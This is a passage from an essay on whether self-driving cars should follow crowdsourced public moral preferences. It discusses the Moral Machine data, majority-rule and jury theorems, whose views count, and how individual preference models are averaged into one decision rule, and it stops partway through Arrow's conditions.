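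Careful procedures can gather better judgments than the Moral Machine did. Noothigattu and colleagues point to a project with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, in which a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees judged which organisations should receive donated food. These people knew the subject, and many of them compared as many as 100 pairs of options, against an average of about 14 in the Moral Machine data. Models of their preferences correctly predicted about 90% of their choices. But accurate prediction shows only that a model has captured what people think, and it could predict prejudiced answers just as well.

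The Moral Machine's creators accept many of these criticisms. In *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, published in Behavioral Scientist, they grant that the public may be biased and uninformed, and that their visitors were not a representative sample. They do not want anyone to translate the results directly into policy or hand them to engineers as code. They think policymakers should consider the data, and could use public preferences to break a tie between experts. Policymakers who reject those preferences, they add, should be ready to explain why.

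This reply works well for the original experiment but poorly for the voting prototype. Awad, Dsouza and Rahwan, who all worked on the Moral Machine, also co-wrote with Noothigattu the paper that presents the same data as a way to "automate decisions". The modest position is much easier to defend, but it differs from automating decisions because policymakers would consult the majority and remain free to overrule it.

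### Equal respect for every voter

Someone can accept that majorities are often wrong and still think they have the right to decide. When people disagree and one view has to prevail, counting each person's view once avoids treating anybody as morally superior. May (1952) gave this idea a mathematical form in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*.

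Suppose that a group votes between two options, A and B, with no abstentions. A voting rule converts every set of votes into a win for A, a win for B or a tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists May's four conditions, which in plain language are:

- **Decisiveness:** the rule gives a result, possibly a tie, for every combination of votes.
- **Anonymity:** if two voters exchange their votes, the result stays the same.
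- **Neutrality:** if every voter changes sides, the result changes sides too.
- **Positive responsiveness:** if A is winning or tied and somebody switches from B to A, then A wins. The same holds for B.

May proved that majority rule is the only rule that meets all four conditions. The reasoning is easiest to follow with an even number of voters. Anonymity means that only the number of votes on each side can matter. If the sides are equal and every voter switches, those numbers stay the same, so the result must too. Neutrality also requires the result to reverse, and only a tie stays the same when reversed. If one voter then switches from B to A, positive responsiveness makes A win, and A keeps winning as more voters switch. By neutrality, the same holds for B. A similar argument covers odd numbers.

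The theorem applies only to two options, but a car can take many positions in its lane. With three or more options, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. As a partial remedy, Dasgupta and Maskin prove in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* that majority rule satisfies five standard conditions, including anonymity and neutrality, across a larger class of possible preferences than essentially any other voting rule.

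Anyone who accepts May's conditions must accept majority rule for two options, so critics of majority rule must reject at least one of them. Neutrality is the easiest to doubt. Many legal systems presume innocence, and requiring a two-thirds majority of a jury to convict deliberately violates neutrality. Someone might similarly think a car should brake in its lane unless a large majority wants it to swerve, on the grounds that steering into a person needs a stronger justification than failing to steer away from one.

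A different form of the prejudice objection also applies here. Neutrality requires the rule to treat a proposal to sacrifice homeless people the same way as a proposal to ignore social status. Anonymity ensures that the rule treats all voters alike, but the policy they choose can still treat the people whom the car may hit unequally.

Equal votes also do not reflect how much each voter stands to lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related defence of majority rule, the Rae–Taylor theorem. If everyone gains the same amount from getting their way, and is equally likely beforehand to favour either option, majority rule gives each person the highest expected benefit. But cyclists and drivers may not have equal stakes. In an invented example, 60 people who never cycle each lose 1 unit of well-being if the car moves towards the lorry, while 40 cyclists each lose 3 units if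 it stays in the middle. The majority votes to keep the car in the middle, which loses 120 units in total, whereas moving it would lose 60.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey showed that weighting each vote in proportion to the voter's stake maximises the total benefit. With those weights, the cyclists win by 120 to 60. Weighted votes violate anonymity, so anyone who finds this outcome fairer takes equal respect to mean equal consideration of people's interests, rather than equal voting power, as May did. May's theorem can't settle which idea is better, because anonymity is one of its premises.

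### Many judges instead of one

The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet provided an argument about accuracy in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a group that decides by majority between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that every voter has the same probability p of being right, that p is greater than one half, and that one voter's being right or wrong has no bearing on whether another is. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty. For 1,001 voters, a correct majority needs at least 501 correct votes, so its probability is

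P(majority right) = Σ C(1001, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 501 to 1,001

where C(1001, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. The table gives the result for various groups.

| Number of voters | Each right 55% of the time | Each right 51% | Each right 49% | Each right 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 51% | 49% | 45% |
| 101 | 84% | 58% | 42% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 74% | 26% | 0.1% |
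| 10,001 | Over 99.9% | 98% | 2% | Under 0.1% |

The improvement from 55% to 99.9% follows from the way independent errors spread out. Among 1,001 voters who are each right 55% of the time, about 551 will be right on average, and the number will usually fall within 16 or so of that. The majority is wrong only if 500 or fewer voters are right, which is more than three times that distance below the average. The same theorem implies that if each voter is right only 45% of the time, the majority is almost certainly wrong, and adding voters makes an error even more likely.

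In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann say that the main metaphysical assumption behind all such theorems is that one option is objectively correct. In the lorry example, engineers can estimate the injuries from crash data, so the public would vote only on how much an injury to a cyclist should count against an injury to an occupant. Anyone who thinks that no ratio is correct can't use the jury theorem to defend this vote. Even those who believe in a correct ratio need a reason to think that voters are more likely than not to favour the right side, and they have no known answer to check the votes against. A prejudice shared by many voters could easily push p below one half.

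Independence is even harder to secure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns against assuming that votes are independent just because voters don't influence one another. Secret ballots prevent voters from copying one another, but the same evidence, language and concepts may lead them to the same mistake. Every visitor to the Moral Machine saw the same kind of picture and faced the same forced choice between two groups.

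A common cause can make the majority less reliable than a single voter picked at random. For example, suppose that half of all questions are worded helpfully and 70% of people answer them correctly, while the other half are worded misleadingly and only 40% do. Each person is then right 55% of the time overall, as in the first column of the table. With 1,001 voters, however, the majority is nearly always right on the helpful questions and nearly always wrong on the misleading ones, so it is right only about 50% of the time. For anyone who thinks that a car should ignore sex, Bigman and Gray's two-option question was probably a misleading one.

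If we considered the helpful and misleading questions separately, voters' errors would again be independent within each group, but voters would be right less than half the time on the misleading questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence. The more shared influences we hold fixed, the more plausible independence becomes, and the less plausible it is that voters are always right more than half the time. The entry defends the claim that larger groups tend to judge better than smaller ones, but rejects the idea that huge crowds are infallible. For larger groups to tend to judge better, there must be, among other things, at least as many questions on which voters are right 60% of the time as questions on which they are right 40% of the time, and likewise for every other pair of rates equally far above and below 50%.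 The invented example breaks this condition, and we do not know whether real moral questions about cars satisfy it.

### Cars that the public will accept

One argument for following the majority is based on public acceptance and doesn't require the majority to be morally right. *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*, a chapter that Bonnefon co-wrote, points out that people can decline to use a machine whose ethics they dislike. It argues that even if philosophers identified the best moral program, that program would do no good if nobody adopted it.

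Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers would kill 100 people over a certain distance. Over the same distance, self-driving cars would kill 20 with program P, which ethicists favour, or 24 with program Q, which the public favours. If travellers use self-driving cars for half of that distance under P, the total is 50 + 10 = 60 deaths. If they use them for 80% of it under Q, the total is 20 + 19.2, or about 39 deaths. Program Q causes more deaths than P over the same distance, but it saves more lives overall because people use self-driving cars more.

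The calculation depends on how many people would actually refuse to ride. The buying intentions that Bonnefon and colleagues recorded in 2015 are a poor guide to that number, although passengers could become more selective if a crash led to news coverage of the software's priorities.

Even if the effect is large, the acceptance argument does not require equal respect for everyone's views, because it gives the most influence to the people whose refusal would most reduce adoption. A buyer can choose another car, but pedestrians can't choose which cars they meet, so those who object have to campaign for a law or a ban. If enough customers insisted on a car that put homeless pedestrians at greater risk, the same reasoning could favour building it. Most people would see this as a reason to overrule the customers or try harder to change their minds. The argument therefore gives a reason to weigh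 public rejection against other moral considerations, and a serious one when thousands of lives depend on adoption, but it does not give the majority authority over those considerations.

### A split of 51 to 49

The four arguments for following the majority differ in strength when opinion is closely divided. The argument from the lack of an agreed theory becomes almost worthless, since it depends on finding an approximation that society agrees on, and in a 51–49 split nearly half of society disagrees. A poll might not even identify the larger side. A random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, and changing the wording of the question can shift the result by more than that.

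A narrow margin does not weaken the equal-respect argument. Under May's conditions, a majority of one vote decides the outcome just as a majority of a million does, and a rule that required a wider margin would violate neutrality or positive responsiveness. But this applies to a real vote among the people entitled to decide, and a survey that comes out at 51 to 49 is only an estimate of how they would vote.

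A close vote weakens the jury argument because it suggests that each voter is only slightly better or worse than a coin. If voters are independent and equally competent, the share of correct votes in a large group will be close to each voter's chance of being right, so a split of 51 to 49 implies that this chance is about 51% or about 49%. At 51%, a majority of 1,001 voters is right only 74% of the time, and it takes about ten times as many voters to reach 98%. At 49%, the majority in that larger group is wrong 98% of the time. Because the split looks the same in both cases, a very large number of voters supports the argument only if we have a separate reason to think that people are better than a coin at this particular question. A small bias shared by the voters would be enough to reverse the majority's answer.

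The acceptance argument can favour the losing side, because it depends on how strongly people object. Suppose 51 of 100 people prefer program A and 49 prefer program B. If five of A's supporters would refuse to ride in a car running B, and 30 of B's supporters would refuse to ride in one running A, then A would keep 70 riders and B would keep 95. A company that wanted the most people in safer cars would choose B, even though the majority preferred A. If both camps objected as strongly as B's supporters do, each program would lose about 30 riders, and a car that avoided the choice might keep more than either.

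## Whose values should be counted?

A carmaker learns from a vote of 51 to 49 only what those hundred people want, and three more voters on the losing side would have reversed the result. Someone therefore has to decide who belongs to the group before looking for a majority in it. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) describes three choices that designers face when they want a machine to follow society's views: whose views to include (which Baum calls *standing*), how to find out what those people think, and how to combine the answers.

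A vote can't settle who has standing, because someone must first decide who can vote. In the United States and other countries, for example, it was men who first voted to give women the vote. Designers of software that learns its values from people face the same problem, because they must first choose which people it learns from. Baum argues that designers who hope to leave the ethics to society will find no single collective view to adopt. Society has many, depending on whom they ask and how they combine the answers, and picking one is itself an ethical decision.

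### Who gets a say

One option is to count only the people who buy or use the cars. Baum imagines a car that lets its occupants choose how it drives, and learns from their habits when they don't choose. According to a study he cites, the way engineers program a self-driving car can change its energy efficiency by 13%. The occupants may like to travel fast, but most of the harm from the extra pollution falls on other people, who would have no say in how the car drives.

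In this invented example, a town of 1,000 adults is deciding whether cars should stay in the middle of the gap between the lorry and the cyclist or move 30 cm towards the lorry. Of the 400 car owners, 70% want the car to stay in the middle, but only 25% of the other 600 adults do.

| Who votes (stipulated) | For staying | For moving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car owners | 280 | 120 | The car stays |
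| All adult residents | 430 | 570 | The car moves |

A company that polled its customers and a council that polled its residents could truthfully claim majority support for opposite rules. Anyone who wants a particular result therefore has a reason to choose who is polled. Baum later wrote a paper on this kind of manipulation. According to a summary from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the think tank he works for, people could even try to change who exists to be counted, through fertility policy or genocide (GCRI's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*).

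The case for counting buyers' values is even weaker for robotaxis, because the company usually owns the fleet and a vote among owners would leave the decision to it. Counting passengers' values would at least include people who face some of the risk, but it would leave out people outside the car, such as cyclists.

Counting all residents fixes that, but it includes people who never use the road and leaves out commuters and tourists who do. A more precise alternative is to ask everyone exposed to the risk, following the common idea that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. But exposure depends partly on the rule. If only people above some level of danger could vote, a rule that protected cyclists very well could bring them below that level, and they would lose their vote on whether to keep it.

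Experts are another candidate, since they may know the injury data and have thought about the arguments. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) expect policymakers to be better informed and more competent moral judges than ordinary people. But they add that philosophers have unusual backgrounds and that the wording of a dilemma affects their intuitions too, so relying on philosophers alone risks "the tyranny of the unusual few". Experts can also disagree with the public. A German government commission, which had 14 members according to Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, opposed any distinction by age, whereas the Moral Machine's visitors clearly favoured the young. Whoever appoints such a panel is also deciding whose values count, and a different 14 people might have reached a different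 answer.

The people who regularly use a town's streets probably have the best claim to a say in rules about them, because they bear the risk and many can't avoid it. Car owners would be among them, with one vote each like everyone else. Baum raises the harder question of whether to include people who would deliberately teach a car to drive dangerously. Excluding them sounds sensible, but somebody would have to define who they are, and he points out that ideas about who is mentally unfit have changed greatly over time.

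### Children and others who can't answer

By Baum's figures, about a quarter of the world's people are under 15. Elections exclude them because they supposedly lack the judgment to vote, but a car can still hit a child who can't assess a traffic policy. Children arguably have more at stake than anyone in whether a car should favour the young.

Baum suggests that leaving children out may matter little if their parents have a say, since parents care a great deal about their children's welfare. This argument is less convincing for self-driving cars, because parents don't all want the same protection. Moving a car 30 cm helps a child cycling to school at the expense of a child riding in the back seat. When Bonnefon and colleagues asked people to imagine riding with a relative, few wanted to buy a car that might sacrifice both them and their relative. A parent imagining that situation would represent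 the child in the back seat better than the child on the bicycle.

A proxy could state what the child would want, but designers would have to choose the proxy and decide how to find out what the proxy thinks. Giving parents an extra vote for each child would increase parents' influence, but not necessarily children's. A children's advocate could represent both the cyclist and the passenger, but would need some way to weigh one against the other. The same problem arises for adults with severe dementia and for future residents, who will live with the pollution from today's cars. Animals have no vote either, and the Moral Machine's strong preference for humans over pets came entirely from human respondents.

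Designers can partly account for young children's interests without a proxy, because a person's interests are often clearer than their opinions. Toddlers are better off not being hit, and no poll is needed to establish that. An engineer can estimate how much each rule would raise or lower the risk to children in cars, on bicycles and on foot, and give those estimates to the adults who decide. The adults would still have to choose how much weight to give these risks, but they could not overlook them.

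### Who answered the Moral Machine

Designers who know whose views they want still have to reach those people. *Reporting Summary* (Rahwan, 2018), a form published with the Moral Machine study, describes the participants as internet users who chose to visit the site. It reports demographic information for about 586,000 of the 2.3 million participants, somewhat more than the published analysis used, and 27% of those 586,000 were women. Awad and colleagues report in their supplement that most of the participants who described themselves were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Little is known about the other three-quarters beyond their choices and rough location.

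Visitors could also play as often as they liked, so some had more influence than others. Such unequal influence can badly distort what a machine learns. Baum gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that became obscene because a vocal minority of users kept teaching it to be. Awad and colleagues checked for a similar problem by counting only each visitor's first completed session, and the results were much the same.

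The imbalance between men and women, or between young and old, may distort the measured strength of a preference, although none of the recorded characteristics reversed any of the nine preferences. That strength matters when two preferences conflict.

There is a more basic problem. The finding compares visitors with other visitors, so it reveals nothing about people who stayed away. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in ten people of either sex is keen on self-driving cars. Among the keen, 60% prefer program A, and among everyone else only 40% do. If only keen people visit the website, men and women there both favour A by 60 to 40, and correcting the balance of the sexes changes nothing. In the whole population, however, support for A is

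(0.1 × 60%) + (0.9 × 40%) = 42%

The sample would be wrong about the majority, even though its men and women agreed.

Awad and colleagues tried to correct the United States sample by giving more weight to visitors from underrepresented groups. They divided visitors and 15 million census records into 300 groups by age, sex, income and education, then dropped the 20 groups that had no visitors, which made up less than 4% of the census data. The correction made little difference to most of the effects, but the preference for pedestrians over passengers changed more, and that is the effect closest to the question of how a car should divide risk between the people inside and outside it. They acknowledge that the method assumes visitors in each group resemble the people in that group who didn't visit.

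Repeating the correction for the other 129 countries would have been difficult, so in the main paper Awad and colleagues treated their visitors as representing a narrower population, the technically minded people most likely to adopt self-driving cars early. This is statistically reasonable, but it also changes whose values are counted. Future passengers are one party to a dispute over risk, and a survey that represents them does not represent cyclists. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat their data as the "final word on societal preferences", and hope that governments will hold inclusive public consultations.

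### What people say and what they do

Even with a perfectly representative sample, designers would still have to decide what to record. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A car would learn to hurry if it watched her drive, but to save energy if it gave her a questionnaire. Both methods are easy to build, and there is some case for treating either result as her true values. The choice can make a large difference. Baum cites a review of 41 studies that measured how much people discount the future, either by asking them or by observing their behaviour. The annual rates ranged from −6%, at which people value future gains above present ones, to infinity, at which they give future gains no value.

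Critics object that people's survey answers may not match what they would do in a real emergency, and suggest putting them in driving simulators instead. In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad and colleagues reply that what human drivers do is irrelevant, because the aim is to learn what people think best "from the comfort of an armchair". A human driver may swerve in panic, but engineers can program a car in advance to do what people would want on reflection.

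This reply works well for split-second crashes but less well for habits. A driver who tells a survey that cyclists deserve plenty of room, yet squeezes past one every morning, isn't acting out of panic. She may be failing to live up to her values, or the answer may have been easy to give because it required nothing of her. Her behaviour is some evidence of how much time she will give up for a cyclist's safety, even if it is poor evidence of how much she should.

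The question is practical because many driving systems learn from recorded data. A company that trains its software to imitate human drivers has chosen to measure behaviour, whether or not anyone there sees this as a moral choice. If a company corrects the software for passing too close to cyclists, it is overruling that behaviour with another standard and needs a source for that standard.

Designers could try to measure what people would want after careful thought. Scientific American suggests that, given time to reflect, most of the Moral Machine's respondents might agree with the German experts. But people can reflect alone or in a group, for an hour or a month, and these conditions may lead them to different conclusions. Baum also doubts that reflection always improves people's views. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned his way to believing that it is wrong to have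 children.

### Preferences about other people

Some of a person's preferences may not deserve to be counted, even if they are recorded accurately. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which concern what someone wants for their own life, from external preferences, which concern what other people should get. He argued that counting external preferences undermines the equality that makes counting preferences attractive, because how well someone fares then depends partly on what others think of them.

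Suppose a car can save either an executive or a homeless man. Each wants to live, so their personal preferences cancel out. If 60 of 100 onlookers would save the executive and 40 would save the homeless man, the total is 61 to 41, and the homeless man loses because strangers value him less. This result hardly treats the two men as equals, even though everyone had one vote.

Almost every preference the Moral Machine recorded was external in Dworkin's sense. Visitors judged what should happen to strangers, in scenarios that did not put the visitors in danger. Removing all external preferences would therefore leave almost nothing to count, and it would remove some that seem admirable. When nearly all of Bigman and Gray's respondents said that a car should treat men and women equally, they too expressed a view about how others should be treated.

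Savulescu and colleagues suggest a narrower exclusion, arguing that a preference for saving one's own ethnic group should not influence policy, however strong it is. The Moral Machine did not cover ethnicity, nationality or religion, but smaller studies have found that many people put compatriots before foreigners, and that some discriminate by race. Their approach keeps the admirable preferences, but it again relies on a moral judgment that does not come from counting people's preferences.

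Dworkin's answer was to give individuals rights that protect them from majorities moved by such preferences. A rule forbidding cars to consider social status would work this way. His distinction is less of a problem for a vote on the 30 cm, provided the voters use the road. A cyclist who wants more room and a passenger who wants to stay away from the lorry are mainly expressing personal preferences about their own safety.

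### One vote per person or per country

The method of combining answers can also give some people more influence than others, most visibly when voters are grouped by country. Suppose three countries are considering a common rule for self-driving cars, and a website has polled some of their residents.

| Country (stipulated) | Population | Website visitors | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 million | 50,000 | 70% |
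| B | 5 million | 200,000 | 35% |
| C | 5 million | 100,000 | 35% |

If every visitor counts once, support is 40%. If every country counts once, the average is about 47%, and two of the three countries oppose the rule. If each country counts in proportion to its population, support rises to about 67%. The rule has majority support only under the last method, even though the responses are the same in all three. Counting each country once gives a resident of B or C 20 times the influence of a resident of A.

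Awad and colleagues discuss the same three options in their supplement and consider each "both justifiable and open to criticism". Weighting by visitors gives more influence to countries where the website was popular. Weighting countries equally gives Luxembourg as much influence as India. Weighting by population lets a few very large countries dominate.

"The Moral Machine experiment" reports results that weight respondents in different ways. The worldwide effect sizes give more influence to countries with more respondents, such as the United States. The analysis that sorted 130 countries into clusters counted each country equally, although the number of respondents ranged from 101 to 448,125. Equal weighting is sensible for comparing countries but would be strange in a world vote, because a respondent from the smallest sample had about 4,400 times the influence of one from the largest.

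There are reasons to give small groups extra weight. Baum mentions the United States Senate, which gives every state two members, whatever its population, to protect small states. A country might deserve protection if its roads or customs differ from those of its larger neighbours. But living in a small country doesn't make a person more vulnerable to cars, so equal respect for individuals favours counting people rather than countries. A world vote is necessary only if all cars must follow the same rule.

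### When a car crosses a border

Instead of using one rule based on a worldwide vote, a carmaker could give each country its own rule and have the car switch at the border. Savulescu and colleagues point out that anyone who wants to program the public's strongest preferences must choose between those that are strongest overall and those that are strongest where the car will operate. Worldwide, visitors to the Moral Machine cared more about saving the young than about saving people who cross legally, but in the Eastern cluster of countries the order was reversed.

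Ignoring such differences could provoke opposition. In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad and colleagues look at the five countries that the accounting firm KPMG ranked most ready for self-driving cars. They suggest that a rule favouring law-abiding pedestrians over jaywalkers might be widely accepted in the Netherlands and Singapore but cause anger in the United States, Sweden and Britain. This is a guess based on survey averages. People in all five countries preferred to spare those crossing legally, some more strongly than others.

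Cars already have to adapt to local speed limits and to driving on the left or right. In a country where people often cross between junctions, a car should also be readier to slow down for them, which requires better predictions. Awad and colleagues think that people in poorer countries with weaker institutions may be more tolerant of jaywalkers because they are used to seeing rules broken. A car could take account of both local crossing habits and this experience without valuing anyone's life less in one country than in another.

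Changing the weights on people from country to country is harder to justify. With the invented weights used earlier, a car would hit one child to spare two elderly people in the first country, and hit the two elderly people to spare the child in the second. If a child and her grandparents walked across the border from the first country to the second, she would gain protection and they would lose it, although nothing about them or the danger had changed. Residents could reply that their country has the right to make its own rules. That argument is most convincing for rules such as speed limits or how much room to leave a cyclist, where residents mostly bear the risks they choose. It is less convincing for rules that rank people by age or status, which would also apply to visitors who had no vote.

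## How would a car turn public opinion into a decision?

Once designers have decided whose opinions to count, they still need a method for turning those opinions into a manoeuvre. *Aggregation* means combining many people's preferences or judgments into one collective decision. *Social choice theory* is the formal study of aggregation rules and which properties they can combine.

Noothigattu and colleagues used Moral Machine data to build a voting prototype that shows how a car might turn public opinion into a decision. It has four steps: collect people's choices, fit a model to each person's choices, merge the models into one, and use the merged model to pick an outcome on the road. The researchers intend it only as a last resort, after technical and legal options have run out.

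### From choices to preference vectors

The data consist of 18,254,285 choices between two outcomes, made by 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine. The software describes each outcome with 23 numbers, or features. Twenty of them count the victims by type, such as man, pregnant woman, female doctor or dog. The other three record the total number of victims, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally, illegally or neither.

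For each visitor, the software then estimates a *preference vector*, a list of numbers giving the weight that the person puts on each feature. Multiplying each feature of an outcome x by its weight and adding up the results gives the outcome's score, written β·x, where β is the vector. People don't always choose consistently, so the model adds a random error to each score. The errors follow a bell curve of the same width for everyone. The probability that a person chooses outcome x over outcome z is then

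P(x over z) = Φ(β·(x − z))

where Φ converts a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 84%, and a difference of 2 gives 98%.

Suppose a voter's vector has these invented weights: −1 for each adult killed, −2 for each child killed, and +0.4 if the victims were crossing on red. Hitting two adults crossing on red scores −2 + 0.4 = −1.6. Hitting one child crossing on green scores −2. The difference is 0.4, and Φ(0.4) is about 0.66, so the model predicts that this voter would choose to hit the two adults 66% of the time.

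The software runs this calculation in reverse, searching for the weights that make each visitor's actual choices most probable. The average visitor made about 14 choices, too few to determine 23 weights, and Noothigattu and colleagues accept that the resulting models may not be accurate. They cite later work that improved predictions by assuming that everyone's weights come from a common distribution, so that the millions of other choices help to estimate each person's weights. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), which draws on interviews about who should receive a donated kidney, concludes that combined preferences can't represent a population if the models of the individuals are wrong.

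### One vector for everyone

A car can't consult 1.3 million models in the split second before a crash, so the software averages their vectors in advance, weight by weight. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the average vector gives every outcome a score as close as possible to the mean of the voters' scores. They would have preferred to match the mix of rankings in the population, but they saw no straightforward way to calculate that. On the road, the car uses the average vector to score each available outcome and picks the one with the highest score.

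Nobody votes in this last step, but the paper's Theorem 4.1 links it to voting. Because of the random errors, the average vector gives a probability to every possible ranking of the outcomes. We can treat these probabilities as an imaginary electorate, in which 10% of the voters hold a ranking that has a probability of 10%. The theorem shows that the outcome with the highest score wins this imaginary election, or ties for first place, under every voting rule that is anonymous, neutral and monotonic. Anonymity and neutrality are two of the conditions May used, and monotonicity means that moving up in people's rankings never makes an option lose. The theorem applies if the errors follow either of two standard models, one of which is the bell curve above.

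The proof works by swapping two options. Suppose a scores higher than b. Since the errors are the same for every option, any ranking that puts a above b is at least as common as the same ranking with a and b exchanged. A rule that treats the options alike and doesn't penalise extra support therefore can't elect b and reject a. The theorem covers many common rules, so designers would not have to argue about which one to install. These rules include plurality, in which the option with the most first places wins, and the Borda count, in which each voter gives an option one point for every option ranked below it.

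The imaginary voters all share the average vector and differ only by random error, so they are far more alike than the real visitors to the Moral Machine, who had different vectors. The theorem shows that the voting rule makes no difference once the software has averaged the vectors, but not whether averaging them was a fair way to combine the real voters.

### What the accuracy tests measured

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the fitting and the averaging separately. They began with artificial voters whose true vectors they knew, so they could check how often the system picked the right winner.

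| Step tested | Data | Agreement with the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the vectors | Artificial voters, 30 choices each | 84.3% |
| Fitting the vectors | Artificial voters, 100 choices each | 92.4% |
| Averaging the vectors | Artificial voters | Up to 93.9% |
| Averaging the vectors | Moral Machine, 2 outcomes per case | 98.2% |
| Averaging the vectors | Moral Machine, 10 outcomes per case | 95.1% |

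The fitting tests used 20 artificial voters, who weighed 10 features and chose among five outcomes. With 20 features, closer to the real 23, agreement after 30 choices fell to 74.6%. With 40 voters and 10 features, agreement rose to 89.3%, which suggests that errors in individual models partly cancel out.

In the Moral Machine results, the average vector agreed 98.2% of the time with a Borda count among the fitted models of individual voters. This figure does not measure how often the models agree with the people. Noothigattu and colleagues could not test that, because nobody knows what the 1.3 million visitors would have chosen collectively in a new case.

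The average vector and the vote produced different choices in about one in 55 two-outcome cases. The two methods will usually produce the same choice when most voters clearly prefer one outcome, so the differences are probably concentrated in cases where opinion is closely divided. If so, the system is less accurate on contested decisions than it is overall.

### Averaging is not majority rule

An example with three invented voters shows how the two methods can lead to different decisions. Voters 1 and 2 moderately prefer outcome a, and voter 3 scores b above a by a larger margin.

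| | Score of a minus score of b | Prefers | Chance of choosing a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 0.8 | a | 79% |
| Voter 2 | 0.8 | a | 79% |
| Voter 3 | −2.0 | b | 2% |
| Average vector | (0.8 + 0.8 − 2.0) / 3 = −0.13 | b | 45% |

Two of the three voters prefer a, but the car chooses b because it averages their scores. The benchmark in the accuracy tests would have chosen a, because it averages the voters' probabilities of choosing a, which gives about 53%. Voter 3's score difference is two and a half times as large as the others', but she is only 98% likely to choose her favourite, while each of the others is 79% likely to choose theirs. Averaging the scores therefore gives her much more influence than averaging the probabilities does.

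The model assumes the same amount of random error in everyone, so it gives larger weights to people who choose more consistently. A visitor who clicked through the scenarios using a simple rule, such as always saving the passengers, could end up with larger weights than one who agonised over every case and sometimes changed her mind. Weighting votes by people's stakes can raise total well-being, but voter 3's 2.0 measures neither her stake nor the strength of her feelings, so it doesn't support defending b on the grounds that she feels more strongly.

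Noothigattu and colleagues raise a related objection to a system that other researchers developed in parallel for matching kidney donors with patients. They point out that if people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, it doesn't follow that society values the young patient nine times as much. Their own weights also come from choice probabilities, so it is doubtful that one voter's weight of 2.0 can be compared with another's 0.8.

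The small number of choices makes this worse. If a vector correctly predicts all of a visitor's choices, doubling every weight makes the model assign those choices an even higher probability. The data then set no upper limit on the weights, so designers have to set one some other way. Averaging also gives more influence to people who exaggerate. Designers could scale every vector to the same length, which would make a win in the three-voter example. But with many features, a voter who puts all her weight on one of them could still outweigh two others who spread theirs.

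A better rule for choosing the single vector might bring it closer to the majority. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study this problem for AI systems that learn from people's comparisons, in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. They ask that the rule satisfy unanimity and majority consistency. Unanimity means that if every voter prefers *a* to *b*, the vector should score *a* above *b*. Majority consistency means that if some vector produces a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair of options, the rule should produce that ranking. Averaging guarantees unanimity, because the average of positive score differences is positive, but it violates majority consistency in the three-voter example.

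Many AI developers skip the individual models and fit one vector to everybody's pooled choices. Ge and colleagues prove that the usual ways of doing this can violate both requirements, so a car built this way could choose one outcome over another that every voter preferred. They also prove that a single-vector rule can't guarantee unanimity if it depends only on which option the majority prefers in each pair. They construct a rule that meets both requirements, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes scoring functions that also rank an option first if it beats every other option by majority. These are improvements, but the guarantees cover only options that people have already ranked, and a car will face new ones.

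### When majorities run in a circle

When a car has three or more possible manoeuvres, there may be no majority view for it to follow. In an invented case, a car can brake in its lane and seriously injure a pedestrian, swerve left into a lorry and injure its passenger, or swerve right and injure a cyclist less seriously. The voters split into three equal groups, each favouring a different manoeuvre.

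| Group | What its members think | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The car should not steer into danger, but if it does, its own passenger should bear the harm | Brake | Left | Right |
| 2 | The car should protect people outside it, above all from serious injury | Left | Right | Brake |
| 3 | The car should protect its passenger, then keep injuries light | Right | Brake | Left |

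Groups 1 and 3 prefer braking to swerving left, groups 1 and 2 prefer swerving left to swerving right, and groups 2 and 3 prefer swerving right to braking. Whatever the car does, two-thirds of the voters would have preferred the same alternative. Every voter has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, a possibility Condorcet described in 1785.

Software could try to break the cycle by comparing two manoeuvres and then comparing the winner with the third. If it starts with braking and swerving left, braking wins and then loses to swerving right. If it starts with the two swerves, left wins and then loses to braking. The manoeuvre added last always wins, so the programmer decides the outcome by setting the order.

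It is hard to know how often real opinions would form such cycles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if every combination of rankings is equally likely, cycles become more common as the number of voters and options grows. A car's planner may generate many candidate paths. But even small systematic departures from that assumption of equal likelihood can make cycles much rarer, and people's opinions about road safety are surely not random.

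The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty extends well beyond majority voting. He considered methods that turn individual rankings into a collective ranking, and set five conditions:

- The method works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a complete ranking without cycles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
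- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on their opinion of a third.
- No one person's preferences always prevail.

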